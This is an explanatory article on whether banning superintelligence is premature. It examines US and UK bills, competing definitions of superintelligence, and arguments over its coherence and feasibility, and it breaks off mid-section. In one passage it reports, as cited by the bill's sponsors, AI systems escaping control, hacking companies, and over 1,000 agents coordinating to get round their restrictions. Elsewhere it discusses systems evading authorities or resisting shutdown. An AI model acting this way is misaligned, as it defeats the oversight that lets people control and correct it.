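# Is it premature to prohibit superintelligence if it may be distant or impossible?

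## What would be prohibited, and why do critics call it premature?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from scientific research and programming to strategy and persuasion. Since 2025, a campaign to prohibit its development has moved from open letters into the legislatures of the United States and the United Kingdom. Critics argue that a ban today would be premature because superintelligence does not exist, may never exist, and is too far off to legislate about sensibly.

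Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at about human level across all or most cognitive tasks, a step below superintelligence. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones. Developers train such a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, which a program alters until the outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually given in FLOP (floating-point operations). Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before a model exists, whereas the model's abilities become clear only afterwards. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US Senate bill of 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. But compute doesn't measure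 ability, and nobody knows how much of it would produce a superintelligence, or whether any amount would.

### From a statement to two bills

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, launched the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. Hardin (2026) reports for FLI, in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, that the signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan also has "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, as well as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and the Duke of Sussex.

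A ban like this, which lasts until stated conditions are met, is a conditional prohibition. The Statement names nobody to judge whether scientists agree, gives no measure of buy-in and proposes no penalty. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In a poll FLI published alongside the Statement, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, claimed from the 5% figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since a person can want some regulation of AI without having any view about superintelligence.

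Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, quoted the Statement among the findings of his 2026 bill to halt the construction of AI data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*). He and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The Act would ban superintelligence permanently, with no clause like the Statement's about scientific consensus. It would also pause advanced AI in general until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

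The two sponsors base their case more on recent events than on forecasts. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that AI systems had escaped control and hacked other companies. It also cites an episode in July in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision) coordinated to get round their restrictions. These incidents are evidence of poor control over present systems, but they bear more directly on the pause than on the permanent ban, because none of the systems had to be superintelligent to do what it did.

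The bill faces "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Its sponsors seem to agree about the present Congress, since they want Democrats to make the bill a priority if the party retakes both chambers in the November midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The day before the unveiling, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that "we will only encourage superintelligence". He also ordered that government documents use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which extends the term to every chatbot.

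The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill to the UK Parliament on 8 September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns that superintelligent systems could cause human extinction, drafted it with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. It is a private member's bill, and *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that such bills very rarely become law because Parliament gives them so little time. Sobel wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security threat "while we still have time to act".

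The government declined to support him on a ban, though it was "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). A government can reject a sweeping bill because it thinks superintelligence is remote, or because it prefers a narrower response to the same worry. Exploring narrower measures is compatible with either reason, so the refusal doesn't show that the government considers a ban premature.

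### One word, several definitions

Whether the prohibited thing is remote depends on exactly what the law would prohibit, and the proposals differ on this. Even the American proposal has two wordings, one in Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and another in the release of 23 September, which survives in reprints such as the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. For the British bill, the wording below comes from the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft written and published by ControlAI.

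| Text | Required performance | Yardstick | Breadth | Test of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement (Hardin) | "outperforming" | "all humans" | "most cognitive tasks" | none |
| US summary, 3 September (Sanders and Casar) | "match or exceed", or easily modified to do so | "human" performance | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | alternatively, able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity |
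| US release, 23 September (Orlando Advocate) | "exceeds" | "human" performance | "most domains" | alternatively, able to destroy or disempower humanity |
| UK draft (ControlAI) | none | none | none | able to do serious damage to UK security by overcoming or evading the authorities |

The verb matters most because AGI, by definition, matches human performance, so the summary of 3 September would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. OpenAI released its model Astra the same day, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it does qualify, the sponsors announced a ban on a product released that day. Critics could then object that the ban outlaws something people already use, but not that it is premature.

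Twenty days later, the wording had changed from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" and from "a broad range" to "most", so AGI no longer falls under the ban automatically. When the bill came out, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) still described both AGI and superintelligence as theoretical, which shows how little people agree even about where existing models stand.

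The definitions also set different standards of human performance. FLI's requires a system to beat "all humans", including the best specialist in each field. The American text refers only to "human" performance, so a court would have to decide whether that means a typical adult, a trained professional or the record holder. In FLI's own announcement, Bengio expected frontier systems to surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years. Those systems would be illegal superintelligence under a broad reading of the American text, but would not count as superintelligence under FLI's definition.

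The phrase about easy modification, which appears only in the earlier summary, would broaden the prohibition further. It would cover a model whose maker had trained it to hold back, if a user could easily undo that training.

ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence without comparing it to human minds. An "artificial superintelligence system" is any AI system that can cause "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This avoids having to settle what intelligence is, but any one of those verbs is enough, and circumventing the police is very different from neutralising an army. A hacking agent that did grave damage while evading detection might qualify even if it had no other advanced abilities, while a system that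 outperformed every living mathematician but could do none of these things would not. ControlAI has also promoted a narrower definition, in an amendment that Sobel argued for. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* covers only systems that meet all three of its conditions, which are being able to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability.

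The 2025 US Senate bill had used yet another combination of criteria for superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists them as long autonomous operation, cognition that matches or exceeds that of humans across most domains, and a potential for self-modification that could defeat human control. This definition again includes matching human cognition, but adds autonomy.

### Banning the product and limiting the steps

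An end-product ban forbids only superintelligence itself, while precursor limits restrict steps towards it, such as large training runs or certain lines of research. If superintelligence is decades away, an end-product ban would have nothing to forbid until then, but a precursor limit would change what companies may do as soon as it came into force.

The Statement, as worded, calls for a ban on an end product, superintelligence, and names no training run or technique that would have to stop. FLI presents it as compatible with rapid work on controllable tools for medicine, energy and education. The 2023 open letter instead proposed limiting a precursor, asking laboratories to pause for six months the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, without banning any end product.

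Sanders and Casar's bill combines both types. Besides the permanent ban and the general pause, it would prohibit systems that display "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Developers would have to submit plans to the new department before starting work and get its approval before public release. Casar told reporters that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

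ControlAI's draft is the most elaborate. It sorts precursors into resources, skills and accelerants, and treats each differently:

- Compute is a resource. The Home Secretary would monitor it through returns and customer registers from designated suppliers. The draft contains no cap and no FLOP figure.
- Skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting close: independent cyberattack, manipulation of people, acquisition of money, and development of dangerous technology. Developers would have to take prescribed precautions, such as filtering training data, to avoid "material improvements" in them.
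- Automated AI research and development is an accelerant, and anyone who intentionally engaged in it would commit a crime. The clause applies to AI that acts with "material autonomy", so a laboratory whose staff approved the aims and methods in advance of every material stage could stay within the law.

The draft's offence of developing superintelligence, in section 7, is formally separate from these controls but overlaps with them in practice. Section 7 also covers people who "facilitate" the development of superintelligence, and it counts activities designed to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitation. Section 8 presumes a substantial risk of superintelligence wherever someone's work has produced such an improvement, which makes recklessness easier to prove. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, and a company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover,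 whichever is greater. A firm that set out to make its model much better at breaking into computer networks could therefore commit the most serious offence in the bill even if nobody had come near to building a superintelligence. As a safeguard, before prescribing precautions, ministers would have to set out to Parliament their reasons for thinking that the rules go no further than the threat requires, and they would have to review that assessment at least every six months.

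### The objection

In December 2025, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued that proposals to ban superintelligent AI "rest on speculation, not evidence" and that today's systems are "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". It preferred monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems. After Sanders and Casar announced their bill in September 2026, ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, granted that advanced AI "presents real questions", but said that many of the worst risks "remain speculative" and that Congress would give up tangible benefits "based largely on predictions about what AI might become".

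The best-known analogy for this attitude dates from 2015, when Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded the Google Brain laboratory, compared fear of killer robots to worry about overpopulation on Mars. In September 2026, President Trump more crudely called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports.

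Not everyone who declined to support the bill holds this view. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for "taking superintelligence seriously" but had reservations about their remedy and asked for a more measured approach.

Set out in steps, the prematurity objection runs roughly as follows.

1. A ban on a technology is worth passing now only if somebody might otherwise build the technology before a later law could stop them, and only if legislators can describe it well enough to forbid it.
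2. Superintelligence fails that test, because it is
   - (a) incoherent: there is no single scale of intelligence on which a machine could stand above everyone; or
   - (b) impossible: the idea makes sense, but nobody can build the thing; or
   - (c) distant: somebody may build it, but not for a long time; or
   - (d) of unknown form: it may come, but in a shape that nobody can yet describe in a statute.
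3. A ban now would therefore be pointless.
4. A ban now would also be harmful, since it would slow or criminalise useful work.
5. Legislators should therefore not pass one now.

Critics often switch between the four versions of the key premise, though they support different conclusions. Strictly, a ban is premature only if superintelligence is distant or its form is unknown, since a ban could then make sense later. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban will always be useless, and if the concept is incoherent, no future parliament will be able to define it either. A critic also can't assert all four versions together, because something distant is at least possible. The most a critic can consistently claim is that one of them must be true.

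ITIF's two statements do not fit neatly into any of the four. ITIF does not claim in either that superintelligence is impossible or distant. Castro argues that nobody has shown the danger is real, so nobody should make sacrifices to avert it. That premise is weaker and easier to defend, but it does not establish step 3, because a danger that is unproven today may still be near.

Steps 3 and 4 are separate charges, and they are in tension. A ban is pointless if there is nothing for it to stop, but it can do much harm only if it stops something valuable. If superintelligence is impossible, a ban on the end product alone deprives nobody of anything, just as a law against perpetual-motion machines would leave engineers free to build engines. It might still frighten investors or waste officials' time, but those harms are modest beside the lost cures and lost growth that critics usually have in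 mind. For losses on that scale, the law would have to reach beyond superintelligence to things people can build, whether through precursor limits, the pause, or a definition loose enough to catch ordinary frontier models. The claims that superintelligence is an incoherent concept and that its form is unknown lend some support to the worry about overreach, because courts and regulators would have to supply the meaning that the statute lacked.

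The harms Castro describes are of this type. He objects to "banning advances in artificial intelligence", which describes the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill far better than it describes the Statement. His objection is a good argument against the pause, and would be equally good if superintelligence were five years away, but it does not apply to a narrow ban on superintelligence itself.

He also argues that a ban would be pointless, but his reason is China. Beijing would carry on, he says, so an American ban would surrender the lead while "doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being distant, and it is hard to reconcile with that view, since a decisive lead is worth worrying about only if AI far beyond today's is within reach of whoever keeps going. Trump's position has the same tension. He told the United Nations that "whoever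 wins superintelligence wins" in the same month that he dismissed AI takeover as a hoax.

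## Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized the modern term, defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote both definitions, then argue against the view that usually accompanies them, that all minds can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. The definitions only compare performance over a range of activities, so whether this objection applies to them depends largely on whether they require such a scale.

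### No ladder of minds

The best-known case against measuring intelligence on a single scale is *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, published on his site The Technium in 2017. Kelly objects that Bostrom graphs intelligence as if it were loudness in decibels, with small animals at the quiet end and geniuses at the loud end. He argues that nobody can rank an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a squirrel by intelligence, because each thinks well in different ways. A squirrel, for example, can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns. Calculators and search engines already beat people in some dimensions and are hopeless in others. Kelly therefore calls "smarter than humans" a "meaningless concept".

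Kelly also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He observes that machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at everything. His reason is an engineer's maxim that nobody can optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the charge that superintelligence is meaningless, since somebody could refute the prediction by building the machine. The maxim also gives the prediction less support than it seems to, because a general system can lose to the best chess program and still beat every human player. A developer can also combine specialised programs into one system that sends each task to whichever program does it best. Kelly expects "societies of mind" of this sort, and expects that some people will want to call them superhuman. Princeton CITP's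 *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post written in reply, cites his essay as an example of an unconvincing argument.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, make a more careful version of the argument. You could list every type of cognitive task, give each a weight, and combine a system's scores into a single number for its intelligence, but somebody else could devise a model about as plausible that gives a very different number. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things, subhuman at others, and prone to mistakes that few people would make. People's standards for human-level AI also change. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, has said that he would probably have called today's models AGI if someone had shown them to him seven years ago, The Decoder reports.

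The two philosophers accept some comparisons between minds, granting that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If every sensible weighting gives the same answer, the choice of weighting doesn't matter.

### Three competitors and four tasks

An invented example shows when that happens. The "best human" column gives the best result any person has achieved on each task, so its four results may come from four different people.

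| Task | Best human | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (problems solved out of 50) | 30 | 33 | 48 |
| Programming (bugs fixed in a day) | 20 | 22 | 40 |
| Forecasting (elections called correctly out of 20) | 15 | 16 | 9 |
| Negotiation (deals closed out of 10) | 5 | 6 | 8 |

System A beats the best human on every row, so any set of positive weights puts it ahead, and we can rank it higher without converting the four units into a common one. Mathematicians call this relation dominance. It gives "better at everything" an exact meaning without requiring a scale of intelligence.

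System B scores 60% higher than the best humans in mathematics, 100% higher in programming and 60% higher in negotiation, but 40% lower in forecasting. Whether it is "smarter" than they are therefore depends on how the tasks are weighted. With equal weights, it scores 45% higher overall. If forecasting counts for 70% of the total and the other tasks for 10% each, it scores 6% lower. The comparison between Systems A and B also depends on the weights, since each outscores the other on at least one task.

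Counting wins doesn't solve this problem, because the count depends on how finely someone divides the list of tasks. B wins three tasks out of four, which is "most" of them. But if we split forecasting into elections, wars, prices, harvests and epidemics, and B loses at all five, it wins only three tasks out of eight. Dominance depends less on how the list is divided, though a finer list might still include some small task at which A loses.

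If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about strange intelligence, real systems will look more like B than A. A definition that required a system to win at every task would be clear but might never apply, because one trivial blind spot would exempt a system that could outplan any government. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows for blind spots but makes the boundary vague. "Greatly" makes it vaguer, since A's margins are small. Many usable concepts have vague boundaries, however, and a system that won by wide margins on 990 of 1,000 varied tasks would be a clear case on almost any reading.

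### General for which problems?

The list of tasks could in principle be endless, and some critics argue that no mind, human or artificial, is general across all of them. François Chollet, then a Google engineer, argued in 2017 that intelligence is always part of a larger system of body, environment and culture. He asked whether a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days on the sea floor, and pointed to feral children, who grow up outside human culture and do not develop human intelligence. He wrote that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. Chollet was arguing against an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself at runaway speed. Even if he is right about that, superintelligence could still be a coherent idea and arrive slowly.

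Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He says no serious writer believes that a mind can work independently of its surroundings. But some minds can cope with a wider range of surroundings than others, he argues, and people can drive cars, fly aeroplanes and walk on the Moon, though evolution prepared them for none of these. On culture, he cites the Go program AlphaGo, which started from recorded games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero taught itself in three days, playing only against itself, to a level far above any human's. This shows that a machine can do without human culture in one domain, but Go is a favourable case because a computer can simulate its rules exactly, and it remains unclear how many other domains are like it.

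Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, revived the argument in December 2025. On a podcast, he called the concept of general intelligence "complete BS" because it is meant to describe human-level intelligence, and humans are specialists. He said that "we suck" at chess because we lack the memory to search through enough moves, and that other animals beat us at some tasks too. He argued that we feel general only because we never notice the problems we can't conceive of, and that "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine" (quoted in Fast Company, 2025).

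Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines (idealised general-purpose computers), which could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He was less struck by human weakness at chess than by the fact that creatures evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess, science and the 747.

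Hassabis's theoretical point doesn't establish his conclusion. A very slow computer with unlimited memory is also universal, so universality can't tell us which of two systems is more capable in practice. His examples are better support because they show how far human abilities reach beyond the conditions that produced them. LeCun's argument doesn't show that people can't be surpassed. If humans are specialists with poor memories, they are unlikely to mark the upper limit of performance. He has also argued that people would stay in charge even if AI became far more capable than they are, which presupposes that "far more capable" means something.

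Both Chollet and Hassabis referred to the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result often cited as proof that general intelligence cannot exist. It states that, averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method does better than any other, including blind guessing. For example, three coin tosses have eight possible sequences. If all eight count equally, a forecaster who sees two heads and predicts a third is right in one sequence and wrong in another. The same holds after a thousand heads, so past tosses don't help predict the next one when every possible sequence counts equally.

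The average includes every world in which patterns break down as often as they hold, and weights each as heavily as a world like ours. Yudkowsky contrasts this average with Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another head after M heads and N tails at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is 151/227, or about two thirds. The rule soon approximates the bias of any lopsided coin and loses very little accuracy when the coin is fair. A fixed estimate of 73% does slightly better if that is the true figure, and badly otherwise. People are more general still, since they can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only estimate that the coin lands heads a third of the time. So methods can differ in generality across the structured problems that tend to arise in the world, even though a specialist may keep a small advantage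 on the problems it is built for.

In 2007 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter turned this thought into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent, and Υ is its intelligence. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, and V is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent can expect to earn in it. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so an environment of 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one of 20. The formula avoids the no-free-lunch result because simple, regular environments have most of the weight.

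The formula proves that a single scale of intelligence can be consistent, but not that there is only one. Program lengths depend on the programming language, so changing the language can reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent earns 0.8 and 0.2 in two environments, and a second earns 0.4 and 1.0. If the environments are 3 and 5 bits long, the first agent scores 0.106 and the second 0.081. In a language that swaps the lengths, the first scores 0.050 and the second 0.138. This is an exact version of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem with Models X and Y. A regulator also couldn't use the measure, because no program can calculate K in general. But an agent that did better in every environment would score higher in any language, so here too the choice of weights doesn't matter when one agent dominates.

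### Intelligence or power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would rather drop the word "intelligence". In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and say that power, "the ability to modify one's environment", is what is at stake. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. In that sense, they write, we are already superintelligent compared with people without technology.

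That explains why we have more power than our ancestors, but not why chimpanzees never acquired the tools. Inventing and using technology takes cognitive ability, even if ability alone is not enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who have the help of AI. In the example above, a person with access to System A could copy its answers and never do worse than A. However capable a machine became, it could do no better than tie with a person who had its help. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that in chess the human partner can hardly improve on deferring to the machine. Even then, their comparison would rate the person and machine together as equal to the machine alone. This leaves out the case legislators worry about, in which a system acts without the person or against them.

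Elsewhere their argument is empirical. They believe that chance limits everyone's performance on many real tasks, and that people are already near the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to experiments in which subjects gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. They deserve credit for making risky predictions, but these predictions compare machines with people task by task, which is all that Bostrom's definition requires. The disagreement is then over how far AI can surpass the best human at certain tasks.

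Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably grow indefinitely. They recognise a danger that capability will lead to power and power to loss of control, but they would rather block the first step than prohibit the technology. Someone could use their terms and still support a ban.

### What a court would make of it

American judges can strike down a criminal law as "void for vagueness" if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that present a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime, estimate its risk without guidance, and decide how much risk was too much. The Court did not object to laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a person actually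 did.

The Sanders–Casar bill's first test is whether an AI "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". If the sponsors' release gives its wording in full, the test similarly names neither the domains nor the humans. The maker of System B could face 20 years in prison or go free, depending on whether the court used a prosecutor's list of four domains or the defence's list of eight. The maker of System A would have much less to complain about, because A exceeds human performance in most domains on either list, unless the more detailed one exposes a weakness. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times shortened the test to a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". That wording, unlike the bill's, would need the single scale of intelligence that Kelly says doesn't exist.

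Congress could close much of the gap by having the proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence publish a list of domains, a test for each and the group of people whose scores AI would be compared with. The 2025 Senate bill paired its definition with a federal programme of standardised evaluations, according to LegisLetter. In the House of Lords in January 2026, Lord Tarassenko recommended a Google DeepMind paper that sorts AI into five levels by comparing it with human abilities, starting with those of an unskilled person (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). Ranking AI against people requires no absolute unit of intelligence, but someone must still choose the tasks.

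The American bill's alternative test is whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. This is a test of power, so it doesn't require a scale of intelligence. It is hard to prove that a system has this capacity, because nobody can safely run the experiment. American courts distinguish this problem from vagueness, and a law may forbid something clearly defined even if prosecutors find it hard to prove.

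British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, though human rights law requires criminal offences to be reasonably foreseeable. The UK draft is less likely to fail that test because it defines superintelligence by the ability to do serious damage by overcoming or evading the authorities. That is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by power. Pinsent Masons reports that Sobel described something else to Parliament, an "entity in its own right" that could improve and replicate itself and resist shutdown. His bill's definition requires none of those traits, so a court would not have to decide whether a program is an entity or a tool.

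The same method works for the precursor skills in ControlAI's draft. A system has cyberattack capability if it can gain unauthorised access to computer systems independently, meaning with only nominal human involvement or without meaningful human control. It has manipulation capability if it can independently get people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm to themselves or others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will never be much better than trained humans at a similar skill, but the clause would apply even if they are right, because it does not require the system to surpass anyone. The vaguest remaining word is "material", which describes the improvements that developers must avoid. The draft ties it to what an expert in evaluating AI would consider a meaningful increase, and lets ministers set thresholds that count as evidence but are not conclusive.

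## Has anyone shown that superintelligence cannot be built?

A statute can clearly define something that nobody can build, such as a perpetual-motion machine. Critics who put superintelligence in that category make claims of very different strength:

- No artefact could be superintelligent, because minds depend on something nobody can manufacture or because human intelligence is already close to the limit.
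- No computer could be superintelligent, though some other kind of machine might be.
- Nobody can build a superintelligence with present methods, above all by training on human data.
- Somebody may build one, but machines will not improve themselves explosively, so it will not arrive suddenly.

### Minds, brains and Gödel

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives two reasons to think that human-level AI is possible. First, the brain is a system of parts that follow physical laws, and we should eventually be able to simulate such a system closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it faster. A critic could answer the first argument by saying that a non-physical mind steers the brain, as Descartes believed. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism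 but finds little evidence for this one, though he doesn't regard the matter as settled. A critic could answer the second by saying that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

Neither of Chalmers's reasons extends to superintelligence. He concedes that emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent, so going beyond human level would require another method. Someone could therefore accept that AGI is possible and still hold that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence. But Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit, and chess programs show that it had not in at least one domain.

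The best-known argument against computers in particular starts from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in a passage quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), argued that we can see these statements to be true, so none of us can be such a system. Turing's reply to this kind of argument was that it works only against a machine that never makes mistakes, and intelligence doesn't require that. *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* disputes his reply on the grounds that a machine that errs at random is still subject to Gödel's theorem. But Lucas also needs people to be consistent, and we often contradict ourselves. *Non-computability of human intelligence* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion without Gödel's theorem, that at least some human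 being "cannot be both Turing computable and sound", but one can accept that and conclude that the human being is unsound.

Even if Lucas was right, superintelligence would be possible. A computer that could not establish a few exotic truths of arithmetic could still outperform every human at nearly everything else. Roger Penrose, who made a related argument, believes that the brain relies on non-algorithmic quantum processes. As Chalmers points out, engineers might one day build those processes into a machine.

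### A proof about learning from data

Today's developers don't emulate brains. They train models largely on records of what people have written and done, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a mathematical proof that nobody can feasibly produce human-like cognition this way. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw flawless examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and has to find an algorithm A, no longer than a fixed length, such that

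Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of possible behaviours, B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s, and n is the length of the longest description of a situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and Ingenia must beat that by a margin ε. The margin can shrink as n grows, though no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. With n = 1,000 and d = 2, a margin of one in a million is enough.

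The result looks odd at first because the standard is so low. Existing chatbots plainly choose human-like replies more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that this performance can't scale up to the range of situations people deal with.

The proof links Ingenia's task to a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Deciding which is true is intractable, meaning roughly that no method can reliably settle every case in a feasible time. If Ingenia had a learning method that always worked, anyone could solve the problem by running it on the strings and checking whether it learned to predict the labels. So, on standard assumptions, Ingenia has no such method.

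The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the error to a change in what D stands for. Van Rooij and colleagues describe the task with D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour need not learn arbitrary strings of bits, so it need not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction disappears. Human behaviour has much structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks, such as the rules of chess reflected in people's chess moves.

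Guerzhoy then replaces human behaviour with the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that computers can't feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although they already do. It would even show that they can't learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The proof establishes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to learn, which was already well known. As an argument against AGI, it has the same weakness as the no-free-lunch theorem.

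Somebody might repair the proof by showing that human behaviour contains a part nobody can learn. People can carry out algorithms, and some cryptographic algorithms scramble their inputs beyond recovery. But it is far from obvious that people can run any algorithm in their heads, and if they use pen and paper, the data can include their written working. Guerzhoy admits that he hasn't proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, so it may still turn out not to be.

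Even if the proof were repaired, it would rule out only one way of building superintelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human-like AI is possible in principle, and their theorem concerns copying human behaviour from examples. A superintelligence need not behave like a person or learn from one. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned to play Go without studying human games. Van Rooij and colleagues call the AI systems of the near future "decoys" at best. But a decoy that outperformed everyone at science and strategy could still fall under the Statement or either of the two bills, which define superintelligence by performance or power rather than resemblance to humans.

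### Systems that nobody can model

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) claim that no machine will ever achieve AGI. If they are right, superintelligence is impossible too, because it would have to hold conversations and cope with surprises at least as well as people do.

They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone can obtain an adequate model of it. They regard the human organism as a complex system, which constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings and has no stable set of possible states. In their view, mathematics can model such systems only in part.

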